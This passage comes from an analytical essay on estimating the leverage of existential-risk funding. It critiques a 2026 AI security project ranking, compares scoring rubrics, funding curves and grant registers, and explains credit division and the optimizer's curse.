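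*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) uses a rubric to rank 68 projects in AI security, which includes protecting AI models from theft and sabotage, containing AI agents that might misbehave, and using AI for cyber defence. AI security covers only part of the risk from AI. Experts scored how much each project would advance AI security, not how much it would reduce existential risk.

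### From interviews to a formula

The researchers came mainly from RAND, a policy research institute, and Irregular, an AI security company. They interviewed five of the 30 experts they invited and drew up a preliminary list of 60 projects. Fourteen experts (seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society) then attended a workshop. They proposed more projects, and each scored the projects on the combined list for importance from 1 to 5.

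Seven other experts scored the effort each project would take, counting coordination and organisational difficulty as well as money. Two researchers searched public sources for existing efforts with the same aim, leaving out student projects and others too small to make much progress. The formula is

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The "+ 1" stands for the new project. If three groups already work on a goal, a fourth gets credit for a quarter of its value. This is crude because it ignores how large each group is. It can also be far from the marginal effect. Suppose one success is enough and the groups' chances are independent. The fourth group then adds an eighth as much as the first did if each has a 50% chance, and 73% as much if each has a 10% chance, but the formula gives a quarter in both cases.

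### What the remapping does

Before averaging the importance scores, Gekker and colleagues converted scores of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions in the scoring guide. A 5 therefore counts ten times as much as a 4 and a hundred times as much as a 3.

| Scores from ten experts | Average before remapping | Average after remapping |
|---|---|---|
| Ten 4s | 4.0 | 10 |
| One 5 and nine 2s | 2.3 | 10 |
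| Ten 3s | 3.0 | 1 |
| One 5 and nine 1s | 1.4 | 1 |

There is a reasonable case for this. On the original scale, the best project can be at most five times as important as the worst, and real projects probably differ by much more. If each of the ten experts is equally likely to be right, a project with one 5 and nine 2s has a 10% chance of being worth 100 and a 90% chance of being worth nothing, so its expected value is 10.

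The argument fails if the 5 came from someone who scores generously or who read the question differently, and the scores alone can't show which it was. The scale also limits how much harm the average can reflect. The average can't fall below −10, however many experts expect a disaster, and a single 5 cancels out ten 1s.

### Why a resource hub beat a deterrence strategy

Workshop participants rated a national deterrence strategy as the most important project. Under this strategy, the US government would say in advance how it would respond, for example with sanctions, if another country stole or sabotaged American AI. They rated a resource hub, a public collection of security guidance and training materials, as the most cost-effective. The last column below divides importance by cost-effectiveness to get the denominator of the formula.

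| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness | Effort × (existing efforts + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| National deterrence strategy | 46.89 | 0.18 | about 260 |
| Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 | about 21 |
| Resource hub | 8.75 | 2.29 | about 3.8 |

The deterrence strategy scores more than five times as high on importance as the online document collection, but its denominator is about 68 times as large. Gekker and colleagues say the number of existing efforts had the least influence of the three factors, so most of the gap probably comes from effort. That seems plausible, because a few people can put documents online, whereas a deterrence strategy needs agreement across a government.

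The hub's first place depends on one expert's score, though. Only one set of scores from the twelve experts fits its published average and standard deviation: one 5, one 4, five 3s, four 2s and one 1. If the expert who gave the 5 had given a 4, the hub's average importance would have been 1.25 instead of 8.75, and its cost-effectiveness would have dropped to 0.33, too low for the top ten.

The strategy's lead on importance is at least as fragile. Nine experts scored its importance, and four of them gave it a 5. Changing one of those 5s to a 4 would move the strategy from first place to seventh.

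The auditing protocols look like a safer choice than either, since they rank eighth on importance and second on cost-effectiveness. But the published list of the ten most cost-effective areas omits them because they already appear on the importance list, so a funder who read only the cost-effectiveness list, which is the closest to a ranking by leverage, would miss them.

The order could be different for existential risk. One project on the list would develop provable ways to prevent an AI system from taking specific actions, such as copying itself out of its developer's control. Its cost-effectiveness is 0.03, about 75 times lower than the hub's. It would still have more leverage if each point of its importance score represented over 75 times as much reduction in existential risk as a point of the hub's. This is possible because training materials might help thousands of companies resist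 ordinary hackers but do almost nothing about an AI trying to escape.

### Commercial interests

Three of the twelve authors work for Irregular, and two of them are co-founders with equity. Irregular sells security assessments, audits and red-teaming, in which a friendly team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. The auditing protocols and a set of red-teaming specifications rank second and third by cost-effectiveness score. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that makes tools for monitoring AI agents, and a risk framework for such agents also ranks near the top. The paper discloses these ties and says its recommendations could expand the market for both companies.

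RAND had the paper reviewed by people with no financial interest in organisations that the recommendations could affect. It gave them the full disclosure and asked whether the interviews, workshop or scoring could systematically favour the companies, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations.

Outside experts gave the importance and effort scores, which limited the companies' influence. However, Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop, and half the workshop participants came from industry. Reviewers can spot a slanted question more easily than a project that nobody proposed. Recalculating the ranking without the industry scores would be an easy further check, although it would leave only seven experts.

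### Nuclear goals scored in words

Scoring in words is one way to avoid the false precision that numerical rubrics can suggest. In a table published in 2023 with support from Rethink Priorities, two researchers listed 28 goals that might make nuclear conflict less likely. They rated how much progress on each goal would reduce nuclear risk (small, moderate or major) and how hard progress would be (from "not very hard" to "almost impossible"). The difficulty rating reflects what additional resources would achieve, so it covers both tractability and neglectedness. Together, the two ratings approximate leverage on nuclear risk.

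Words can't be multiplied, but they can rule goals out. A goal drops out if another has at least as large an effect and is no harder, and is better on one of the two. Of the 26 goals with both entries filled in, four clearly survive:

- reducing the number of warheads per missile (major, moderately hard)
- reducing the odds of nuclear accidents (major, moderately hard)
- improving early warning systems (moderate, somewhat hard)
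- promoting policies that limit when states would use nuclear weapons, other than a pledge of no first use (small, not very hard)

A fifth, preventing existing arsenals from growing, may belong with them, because the table puts its effect at "moderate or major".

This shortlist makes no assumption about how much larger a major reduction is than a moderate one. But the researchers did less work on the later entries in the table, which include three of the four shortlisted goals. They called the post unfinished and wrote most of it before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Two goals have entries that read "We ran out of time". The researchers also tentatively thought the whole category was less promising than the three others they had planned to cover.

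The verbal ratings are too coarse to separate most of the goals. Eight have the same pair of ratings, a moderate reduction that is moderately hard to achieve. One of these, "increasing or decreasing the accuracy of nuclear weapons", doesn't specify which direction would help. The researchers point out that telling whether an intervention would raise or lower risk is a real problem in this field. For example, limiting the damage from a nuclear war could weaken deterrence and so make war more likely.

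### How many times better?

Evaluators can compare two projects at a time and say how many times more valuable one is than the other, instead of scoring each project separately. A series of these ratios puts all the projects on one scale without anyone having to estimate basis points.

In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Nuño Sempere (2022) asked six researchers from the effective altruism movement to compare the value of 15 documents, ranging from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. Each researcher spent one to two hours on the task. Sempere had hoped to use their answers as a common unit of research value.

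The ratios were often inconsistent. One participant, Misha Yagudin, valued one document at twice a second, the second at 100 times a third, and the third at twice a fourth. These ratios imply that the first document was 400 times as valuable as the fourth, but he said 33 when he compared the two directly. Another participant, Gavin Leech, tried to be consistent and mostly was, but the values of one pair differed by a factor of 10 or 50,000 depending on which chain of comparisons was used.

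Sempere combined the different routes with a geometric mean, which gives 115 for Yagudin's two figures. This treats the chain of three answers as equally reliable as the single direct answer, even though an error in any of the three would affect the chain's result. A commenter suggested placing every document on a logarithmic scale so that the positions fit all the answers as closely as possible. For these four answers, that method gives a ratio of about 62. Jonas Moss's *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons* also uses a statistical method to turn such answers into values.

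Better statistical methods can reduce inconsistencies in one person's estimates, but they can't resolve disagreements between people. In one participant's estimates, the most valuable document was about 130,000 times as valuable as the least valuable. In another's, the ratio was about four trillion. The participants agreed much more on the order of the documents. Linch Zhang, the forum user behind the much-quoted price per basis point, also took part and said he had little intuition for these values. He thought the impact of research depends on whether a few specific things happened because of it, such as a funder making a better decision.

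In a later experiment, six people valued nine AI safety grants, and most of the six used two methods. The 90% ranges that the same person gave for the same grant often did not overlap. After an hour of discussion, the group's ranges mostly overlapped. The participants may have learned from one another or wanted to agree.

People also need a clear description of what they are comparing. For *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, 50 people with experience in AI safety valued various goods in units of one extra safety researcher. The median answer equated one researcher with $125,000 given to a good grantmaker, though answers varied widely. The answers also implied that improving US AI policy by five percentage points was worth about the same as $8.1 million or 32.5 good explanatory videos. One commenter thought this value for the policy improvement was far too low, given the power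 of the US government. Another preferred the videos, partly because he doubted that five points would change much. They disagreed largely about the size of the improvement, so averaging their answers would be of little use to a funder.

### Marginal values for successive amounts of money

A single score can't show how much money a project should get. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises the donor Jaan Tallinn, asks its evaluators for a curve instead. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a round with twelve evaluators, called recommenders. For each applicant, a recommender specifies how valuable another dollar would be at each level of funding. The recommender only needs to give the value of the first dollar and the amount at which more money would be worthless.

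The recommenders discuss and revise their curves. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he wants to defer to each. Software then allocates the budget in small increments. Each increment goes to the recommender whose next dollar Tallinn values most, and that recommender's curves determine which applicant receives it. Tallinn can adjust the final amounts.

Here is an invented example with one recommender and two applicants. Applicant A's first dollar is worth 10 points, and the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $1 million. Applicant B's first dollar is worth 6 points, and the value of each further dollar reaches zero at $3 million.

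| Budget | Applicant A | Applicant B | Value of the last dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | $400,000 | $0 | 6.0 |
| $1 million | $500,000 | $500,000 | 5.0 |
| $2 million | $667,000 | $1,333,000 | 3.3 |

A rubric would rank A first at any budget. That ranking is right for the first $400,000, but B should get five-sixths of any money beyond that. If the points were basis points of existential risk, each curve would show an applicant's leverage at every level of funding.

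In practice, each recommender's points reflect whatever that person values. For its 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund said it hoped that main-track grants would support fairness, freedom and many other values needed for humanity's survival and flourishing. Recommenders don't need a shared unit, because the software compares a recommender's points only with that person's other points. This makes the process easier to run, but nobody can tell from the points how much risk the grants remove.

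Like the remapped importance scores, the process gives a lot of weight to enthusiasm. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) says the system generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited to fund, rather than ones everyone likes. In that round, the Charter Cities Institute was recommended for $119,000 even though more than one recommender publicly disowned the grant.

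In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, was recommended for $1.6 million. Three recommenders on a specialised track accounted for 97% of it, and the six on the main track accounted for the rest. A simulated recommender that averages everyone's curves added nothing to this total, although this may only mean that the others had already recommended enough. Relying on the most enthusiastic recommenders helps when only a specialist can see why a project matters, but it also funds projects that one person overrates.

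In 2025, applicants could for the first time take part of their funding as a pledge to match other people's donations. The software raised the scores of those who did, to reflect the outside money they would need to attract. This increase is justified only if the other donors would otherwise have spent their money on something less useful, rather than giving it to the same applicant anyway.

### When a rubric is good enough

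The best argument for rubrics is that funders would otherwise often rely on unstructured opinion. A rubric makes the funder consider the same questions for every applicant, even dull questions such as who else is already doing the work. It also reveals disagreement, which a committee's final decision can hide. Rubrics are also quick to use. The experiment on AI safety grants took roughly three to five hours of people's time per grant, and a careful pathway model would take much longer. At the experiment's rate, 68 projects would need at least 175 hours.

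The main weakness of a scoring rubric is that its scores don't show the reasoning behind them. If new evidence shows that governments ignore warnings, an analyst can change one line of a pathway model, but with a rubric, experts have to score the projects again. Rubrics also score each project separately, even when one project's value depends on another. A threat to punish the theft of AI models deters nobody unless someone can detect a theft and identify the thief, so the deterrence strategy is worth more if AI companies and governments share information about attacks. The workshop scored these as different projects, and the formula doesn't account for the connection.

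A score can be used to measure leverage when a project with twice the score removes about twice as much risk per unit of effort. This is most likely if the projects target the same risk, need similar amounts of money and are unlikely to backfire. Even then, only a large gap in scores is strong evidence that one project is better than another. Suppose each cost-effectiveness score in the AI security ranking has a 90% chance of being within a factor of ten of the true value, with independent errors. With no other information, the hub would have a 90% chance of being better than the deterrence strategy. Incident reporting, at 0.59, would have only a 52% chance of being better than security standards, at 0.54.

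So a rubric is better for cutting 68 projects to ten than for choosing among the ten. One unusual score can move a project far up or down the ranking, so the funder should ask the expert who gave it for reasons before dropping or promoting the project. If an expert gives a 5 because of something the others didn't know, that information is more useful than the average score.

A funder could check the best project against a price threshold by estimating one project with a pathway model and using the result to convert the scores into basis points. If the auditing protocols removed 0.1 basis points per $1 million, the hub's higher score would imply about 0.13. But if that one expert had given a 4 instead of a 5, the same conversion would give the hub only 0.02.

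## Registers and tracking tools for projects

For the AI security ranking, two researchers had to search public sources to find out who was already working on each of the 68 projects. A register, meaning a list of projects with the same entries for each one, would have saved them much of that work. An analyst who wants to estimate leverage needs these entries:

- the goal, and the step in the causal chain that the project acts on
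- the people and money it uses
- other efforts with the same goal
- prerequisites, meaning anything that must exist before the project can have an effect
- its status, with the date when someone last checked
- its results so far

The analyst uses a project's goal and step to decide which probability it changes, and its people and money to work out the cost. Other efforts and prerequisites affect how much the project adds. The analyst can use the status and results to drop projects that have ended and correct estimates that turned out wrong.

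### How a missing entry changes a ranking

Suppose three pandemic projects each ask for $1 million. The first would develop software to detect unfamiliar viruses in sewage data, the second would draw up response plans for health authorities, and the third would stockpile masks. Judged separately, they would reduce risk by 0.30, 0.24 and 0.18 basis points.

The software is useless without a national network of testing sites, and the government has only a 40% chance of building one. The software's expected reduction is therefore 0.12. Another team is already writing response plans and has a 60% chance of producing plans that work just as well. The new plans matter only if that team fails, so their expected reduction is 0.24 × 40%, or about 0.10.

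| Basis points removed | Neither entry | Prerequisite only | Duplicate only | Both entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Response plans | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Masks | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Each project ranks first in at least one column, although nobody has changed an estimate of how well any of them works. (Dividing by existing efforts plus one, as the AI security rubric does, would put the plans at 0.12 and leave the masks in first place.)

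A prerequisite can also be worth funding. If the funder pays for the software and can also ensure that the government builds the network, the software's effect rises by 0.18 basis points, the same amount that the masks remove. Any other benefit of the network is additional.

### The tools available in late 2026

Most public records list grants. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) lists 21 grantees who received a total of $875,150, and the fund's reasons for choosing them. The fund also keeps a public database of its grants. Longterm Wiki's *Conducting postdoctoral research at Harvard on the psychology of EA/long-termism* (2026) copies one entry from that database, a grant of $50,000 to Lucius Caviola. The copy's field for the grant's status is still empty seven years later. Language models write the wiki, and its creator has warned that uncited percentages may well be guesses.

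The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes the sum it recommends for each applicant, broken down by track. Manifund gives budgets to experts, called regrantors, who decide what to fund. Its register, *Where regrantors give*, is more detailed. It lists the date, regrantor and amount for each of 331 grants, worth $5.1 million in total, and often the regrantor's reasons, but it has no column for outcomes.

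Counting each grant in this register as a separate effort would overstate the number of existing efforts, because the 331 grants went to only 201 projects. Forethought, which studies how to manage the arrival of superintelligent AI, received money from five regrantors and would be counted five times. The grant amounts can also understate a project's cost. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, received $135,000 from regrantors in the latest funding cycle but raised $238,000 overall.

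In *We're building grantmaking.ai*, Matt Brooks and a small team explain that outsiders can't tell whether a project has all the money it needs or will run out within months. To help fill this gap, the team creates project profiles from public sources, and the people behind each project can add how long their money will last and where else they have applied. Anyone who receives a grant from the site's first $1 million round must also publish a short update every quarter. The team aimed to make its grant decisions by 28 July 2026, so there has been little time for results.

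Maps of the field list organisations instead of grants. *Map of AI Safety v2* (Robertson, 2025) has 16 categories, such as governance and career support, and a "graveyard" for discontinued projects. It is a good place to start looking for duplicates, but its categories are broad. Dozens of groups do "empirical research", and most are not duplicating each other's work.

AI-Plans is a site where users post plans for making AI systems safe and criticise one another's plans. According to its $10,000 funding request, the site has over 180 plans and aims to rank them by their strengths and vulnerabilities. A plan can rank highly there even if nobody is carrying it out or knows what it would cost.

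| Tool | Who updates it | Latest sign of upkeep | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund database | The fund | Online in March 2026 | None |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund tables | The fund, after each round | 2025 round | None |
| Manifund | Manifund | Grants from June 2026 | None |
| grantmaking.ai | Project teams and reviewers | Grant round in July 2026 | Quarterly updates promised |
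| AISafety.com map | The site's team, using readers' suggestions | March 2026 | Closures only |
| AI-Plans | Users | Early 2025 | None |
| Longterm Wiki | Language models, under one editor | March 2026 | A status field, empty in the example |

Manifund and grantmaking.ai were clearly active in the summer of 2026. AI-Plans held a hackathon in January and February 2025, which it advertised in *Join the AI Alignment Evals Hackathon*, but it is unclear whether anyone still maintains the site. Maintaining these tools often depends on volunteers. In November 2024, the update date on AI Watch, a register of people and organisations in AI safety, was still June, and its maintainer, Issa Rice, was asking for money and unpaid help.

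None of these tools appears to have a standard field for prerequisites. An analyst would have to ask each team what its project depends on and add the answers by hand.

### What became of the grants

The registers leave out outcomes, so someone has to look for them later. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) did this for 23 grants that were at least two years old. He searched Google and two forums for each grantee and compared what he found with what the grant was meant to achieve. He left out five other grants because of possible conflicts of interest.

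| Outcome | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere described this as a success rate of 30–40%. In the table, 11 of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected, and they account for 41% of the money. If the six grants with very little information all went well, the rate by number would be 74%. Some of them may have gone well, since Sempere followed up on a few grantees who seemed to have produced nothing and found work that was unpublished or hard to locate.

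The categories also depend on what people expected. A grant that was expected to achieve little counts as a success if it does achieve a little. EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund, expects most early-stage grants to return little or nothing, with an occasional big success making up for the rest. If so, a success rate is a poor measure of a portfolio, because two successes worth 50 units each are worth about nine times as much as 11 successes worth one unit each.

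One of the grants gave $39,000 to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. In the two years after the grant he made nine videos, which averaged 107,000 views, compared with about 20,000 for his earlier ones. If he received the same amount each year, each view cost about 8 cents (Sempere says 7). Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but he couldn't tell whether the videos had led anyone to become a researcher or donor.

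The videos' effect on risk depends on what share of views lead to an additional researcher. Suppose one view in ten million does, and each researcher works for five years and removes 0.03 basis points of AI risk a year. Excluding salaries from the cost, the videos then remove about 0.18 basis points of total risk per $1 million, the same as sewage testing. If the share is one in a million, the same number of views removes ten times as much risk.

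A retrospective evaluation of existential risk work can measure output per dollar, and with more effort it might trace a few viewers into research jobs, but it cannot measure a reduction in the chance of extinction. *Looking Back to Give Better* describes how GiveWell's researchers check whether a grant achieved its projected impact, which they can do because global health programmes have measurable effects.

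In more recent grant reviews, it is also hard to decide what counts as a success. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* (2025) describes a team funded for software to check the designs of drug trials. The team made its method about ten million times more efficient and showed it to regulators, then switched to AI safety research after GPT-4 came out. A register with one box for success would need a rule for such cases, preferably one the funder wrote before making the grant.

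Outcomes would still be useful for checking a funder's judgement, even if they couldn't be linked to risk. Bergal (2023) reported that the Long-Term Future Fund raised its funding bar at the end of 2022, and that the new bar would have excluded 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. If the fund recorded outcomes, it could compare those grants with the rest to see whether its ratings predict how well grants turn out. Sempere found that grantees who had already done similar work seemed to do significantly better.

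Funders have reasons not to publish this information. Sempere kept most of his individual assessments private because they were speculative and a bad review could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk. One fund manager added that grantees might be less candid if their failures became public. A funder could avoid both problems by publishing totals and keeping individual results private for use in its own models.

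### Dividing the credit

Even when a project clearly succeeds, several funders may claim the same success. Timaeus, an AI safety research group, received early grants from Manifund's regrantors. Manifund says in *What makes a good "regrant"?* that these regrantors were the first funders, though not the biggest, which let Timaeus start months earlier. It also thinks their public comments probably helped Timaeus raise more from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. According to FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts*, Timaeus has since merged into a much larger nonprofit. If each funder took credit for everything that would not have happened without it, the shares could total far more than 100%.

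In the simplest case, two teams are both necessary for a result. Each then has a counterfactual effect of 100%, so their effects add up to 200%. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, recommends using the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that always adds up to the total. A team's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over all the orders in which the teams could have joined. Here, each team adds nothing if it joins first and everything if it joins second, so each gets 50%.

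In one of Sempere's examples, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can together fund one project that costs $2,000 and is worth 15 units, or each can fund a separate project worth 10 units.

| | Total value | Counterfactual effect of each donor | Shapley value of each donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint project | 15 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Two separate projects | 20 | 10 | 10 |

If both donors maximise their counterfactual effect, they choose the joint project and achieve less. If both maximise their Shapley value, they choose the separate projects.

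This works because Alice and Bob are both still free to choose. Suppose Bob has already given his $1,000 to the joint project and can't get it back. Alice can then complete it, for a total of 15, or pay for her own project, for a total of 10. She should complete it, but her Shapley value is still higher for her own project, at 10 compared with 7.5. Sempere chose a measure that ignores who goes first so that donors gain nothing by waiting for someone else to commit. That makes it a fair way to share credit, but a funder deciding on the next grant should take existing commitments as given and use the counterfactual effect.

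Counterfactual effect and Shapley value also differ when efforts are duplicated. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently, so each had a counterfactual effect of zero and a Shapley value of half. A funder who knew that Newton would succeed should not have paid Leibniz to do the same work, even though Leibniz would get half the credit.

Shapley values also depend on how a register divides up the participants. In another of Sempere's invented examples, a charity spends $100,000 on reminders, and an extra 500,000 people get vaccinated. If the government counts as one participant, the charity gets credit for half of the extra vaccinations, at $0.40 each. If the government counts as ten separate agencies, all of them necessary, the charity gets credit for one-eleventh, and its cost per vaccination rises to $2.20. Two funders therefore have to agree on a list of participants before they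 can compare their Shapley values.

### When the output is a small part of something larger

Some projects contribute to a goal that needs hundreds of similar projects. In 2026, a staff member at the AI safety group Palisade compared this to building a wall that needs 70 million bricks, or perhaps 50 million with clever design. A team spends six months making 100,000 bricks. If someone uses them to build kilns that make many more bricks, the project may have been extremely valuable. If someone else starts a school that trains a thousand teams of brickmakers, bricks become plentiful and the first 100,000 hardly matter. If neither happens, nobody finishes the wall. The staff member therefore looks for projects that start or speed up a process of growth, unless that process would almost certainly succeed anyway.

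The argument assumes that the other brickmakers are unlikely to stop just short of the target. Suppose the wall needs 50 million bricks, the team makes 100,000, and the number that everyone else makes is equally likely to fall in any tenfold range between 100,000 and 10 billion. The chance that the others fall short by no more than 100,000 is then about 0.017%. The team should therefore expect to contribute about 0.017% of the wall's value, although it makes 0.2% of the bricks. A model that gave the team credit in proportion to its bricks would overestimate its leverage by a factor of about 12.

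The staff member's real example was Palisade's first YouTube video, which had 850,000 views. If AI policy changes only once 70 million Americans understand the danger, the video is like a batch of bricks. But public opinion may not have such a threshold. If each additional informed voter makes a good law slightly more likely, the video deserves proportional credit even if nobody reaches 70 million people. To tell the two cases apart, an analyst needs to know how much output the goal requires, how much already exists, and whether half the required amount would be worth anything.

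## Estimating leverage from sparse evidence

A register can record how many people watched a video or how many testing sites a grant paid for, but not how much the video or grant changed existential risk. Analysts have to estimate this from indirect evidence: the frequency of smaller disasters, near misses, experiments on single steps, models, and expert judgement.

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviews 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard and rates the methods behind them. The ratings are informal, and the table gives some of them.

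| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation from past events and simple models | Low | Low | High |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low |
| Adapted scientific models, such as climate models | High | High | Very low |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High |
| Surveys of experts | Medium | Low | Medium |
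| Structured discussion among experts | High/medium | Medium | Low |

Extrapolation works best for natural hazards that leave a long record, such as asteroid impacts. When the record contains no event large enough to threaten humanity, analysts assume a mathematical shape for the distribution and extend it to larger events. The estimate depends heavily on that shape. Suppose the chance that a pandemic kills more than x people is proportional to 1/x^a. If a is 0.5, about one in 90 of the pandemics that kill a million people would go on to kill eight billion. If a is 1, only one in 8,000 would. A few dozen past pandemics may not be enough to tell the two values apart.

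The historical record can also mislead because only survivors can read it. If some kind of disaster always destroyed humanity, people would never find one in their past, however likely it was. Researchers call this gap the anthropic shadow.

Near misses can supplement a short record. If asteroids of a certain size have a 0.4% chance of hitting the Earth each year, there is a 67% chance that a century of records contains no impact. But a circle centered on the Earth with ten times its radius has 100 times the area, so about 40 such asteroids should pass through it in a century. An astronomer who counted them could estimate the impact rate to within about 16%. Nuclear near misses are harder to use, because nobody knows what fraction of false alarms would end in war.

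Models of unprecedented events usually multiply the probabilities of more familiar events. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that research on more dangerous flu strains causes a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, in which a laboratory infection is followed by a failure of biosecurity, but their results differ by more than seven orders of magnitude.

That leaves opinion, which 45% of the sources in the review relied on at least in part, including every source on AI. How an interviewer phrases a question can change the answer. When David Manheim asked infectious disease specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people, they disputed that it could ever happen. After he asked what properties such a disease would need, they gave useful estimates that roughly agreed. Either the questions helped them think about an unfamiliar case, or Manheim persuaded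 them that such a disease was possible.

### The size of a risk and the effect of a project

All this evidence concerns the size of a risk. There is far less evidence about how much a project reduces it. Suppose some catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening each year. Leaving aside the anthropic shadow, a record of 3,000 years without one would show with 95% confidence that the risk is no higher than that. To detect that a project had cut the risk by a tenth, an analyst would need about 760,000 years of records with the project and as many without it.

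Experiments can only test the steps between an intervention and its effect on extinction risk. A city could put a harmless virus into its sewers and measure how long the testing sites took to find it. This would improve the estimate for detection in the pathway model, but not the estimate of how much an early warning lowers the chance of extinction.

Asteroids are an exception, because astronomers can count the ones they have found and calculate where they are going. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a forum post, puts the risk of an extinction-level impact at one in a million per century, and the cost of ruling out an imminent one at roughly $100 million. If that money removed the whole century's risk, reducing extinction risk by one basis point would cost $10 billion. Sewage testing, at $5.6 million per basis point, looks nearly 1,800 times cheaper, but its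 price comes from a chain of guesses. Ranking the two by price means comparing a fairly solid number with a very uncertain one, which favours the uncertain one whenever errors make it too low.

### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who pick the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. Let μ be a project's true value and V its estimate, which equals μ plus an error that averages zero. Call the project with the highest estimate w and the project that is really best b. Then

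average of V(w) ≥ average of V(b) = μ(b) ≥ average of μ(w)

The first step holds because w has the highest estimate by definition, the second because the estimate for b is unbiased, and the third because no project is better than b. On average, the winner's estimate is therefore at least as high as its true value, and normally higher.

The top-ranked project can look far better than it is when estimates are uncertain by factors of ten. Suppose ten projects are equally good and the error in each estimate has a standard deviation of a factor of ten. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the top project typically looks 10^1.54, or about 35 times, better than it is. With three projects the figure is 7, and with 30 it is about 110. A funder who invites more applications will therefore typically see a higher top estimate, even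 if the applications are no better.

This matters most when a funder compares the winner with a fixed price. If all ten projects actually cost $35 million per basis point, the winner will typically seem to cost $1 million, which meets even Sempere's strictest threshold.

Real differences between the projects reduce the problem. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with evenly spaced true values, and later corrected a mistake in the simulation that had made their disappointment figures too low (Smith and Winkler 2007). If the true values are one standard deviation of the error apart, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time and is disappointed by 0.54 standard deviations on average, not 0.22 as first reported. If they are two standard deviations apart, the figures are 92% and 0.21.

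The curse also distorts the ranking when some estimates are rougher than others. Suppose the estimates for five of the ten equal projects have errors of a factor of two, and the estimates for the other five have errors of a factor of ten. One of the rougher estimates will rank first about 88% of the time.

### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a judgement about how good projects tend to be before anyone looks at this one. They call this "disciplined skepticism". On a logarithmic scale, with normal distributions, the correction is simple. If true values have a standard deviation of t and errors have a standard deviation of s, both in factors of ten, the funder should keep only this share of a project's apparent lead over a typical project:

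t² ÷ (t² + s²)

Suppose true values have a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude and the estimation error has a standard deviation of 1. The share of a project's apparent lead that remains after correction is then 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 1), or 0.2. If a project looks 100 times better than a typical one, its apparent lead is two orders of magnitude and its corrected lead is 0.4. The corrected estimate is therefore 10^0.4, or about 2.5, times the value of the typical project.

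The table applies the formula to the same estimate of 100 times, with other assumptions.

| Spread of true values | Corrected estimate if the error is a factor of two | Corrected estimate if the error is a factor of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Half a factor of ten | 29 | 2.5 |
| One factor of ten | 68 | 10 |
| Two factors of ten | 90 | 40 |

These corrected figures are medians, but a funder should compare projects by their means. In the example, the project's mean is 4.3 times the value of the typical project. The mean of all projects is 1.9 times that value, so the project is about 2.2 times as good as the average.

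Shrinking the estimates toward the typical value can change their order only if some are rougher than others. Suppose true values have a spread of half an order of magnitude. A project that looks 100 times better than typical, with an error of a factor of ten, has a corrected mean of 4.3 times the typical value. One that looks only ten times better, with an error of a factor of two, has a corrected mean of 6.5 times the typical value and should rank higher.

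The same assumptions give a rough estimate of how much a ranking helps when evidence is sparse. Suppose a funder ranks ten projects whose true values spread by half an order of magnitude, using estimates with an error of a factor of ten. The top-ranked project typically looks 52 times as good as a typical project but is really 2.2 times as good, while the best of the ten is 5.9 times as good. Following the ranking is therefore still about twice as good as choosing at random, even though the top-ranked project's estimated value is far too high. If the error were only a factor of two, the top-ranked project would be 4.6 times as good as a typical one.

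The weak point is the spread of true values, which nobody has measured for existential risk projects. In the table, the corrected estimate for a rough project is 2.5 if the spread is half an order of magnitude and 40 if it is two orders of magnitude. *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025), which is about experiments rather than charities, warns that Bayesian methods may be especially sensitive to the prior when applied to selected results. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) doubts that the Bayesian remedy solves the problem for charities, and argues that the curse is most worrying where people understand the uncertainty poorly, as is the case for most existential risk projects. That is a good reason to try several priors, but using no prior is also an assumption, because it treats a project 100 times better than typical as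 no more surprising than an ordinary one.

### Karnofsky's objection and the reply

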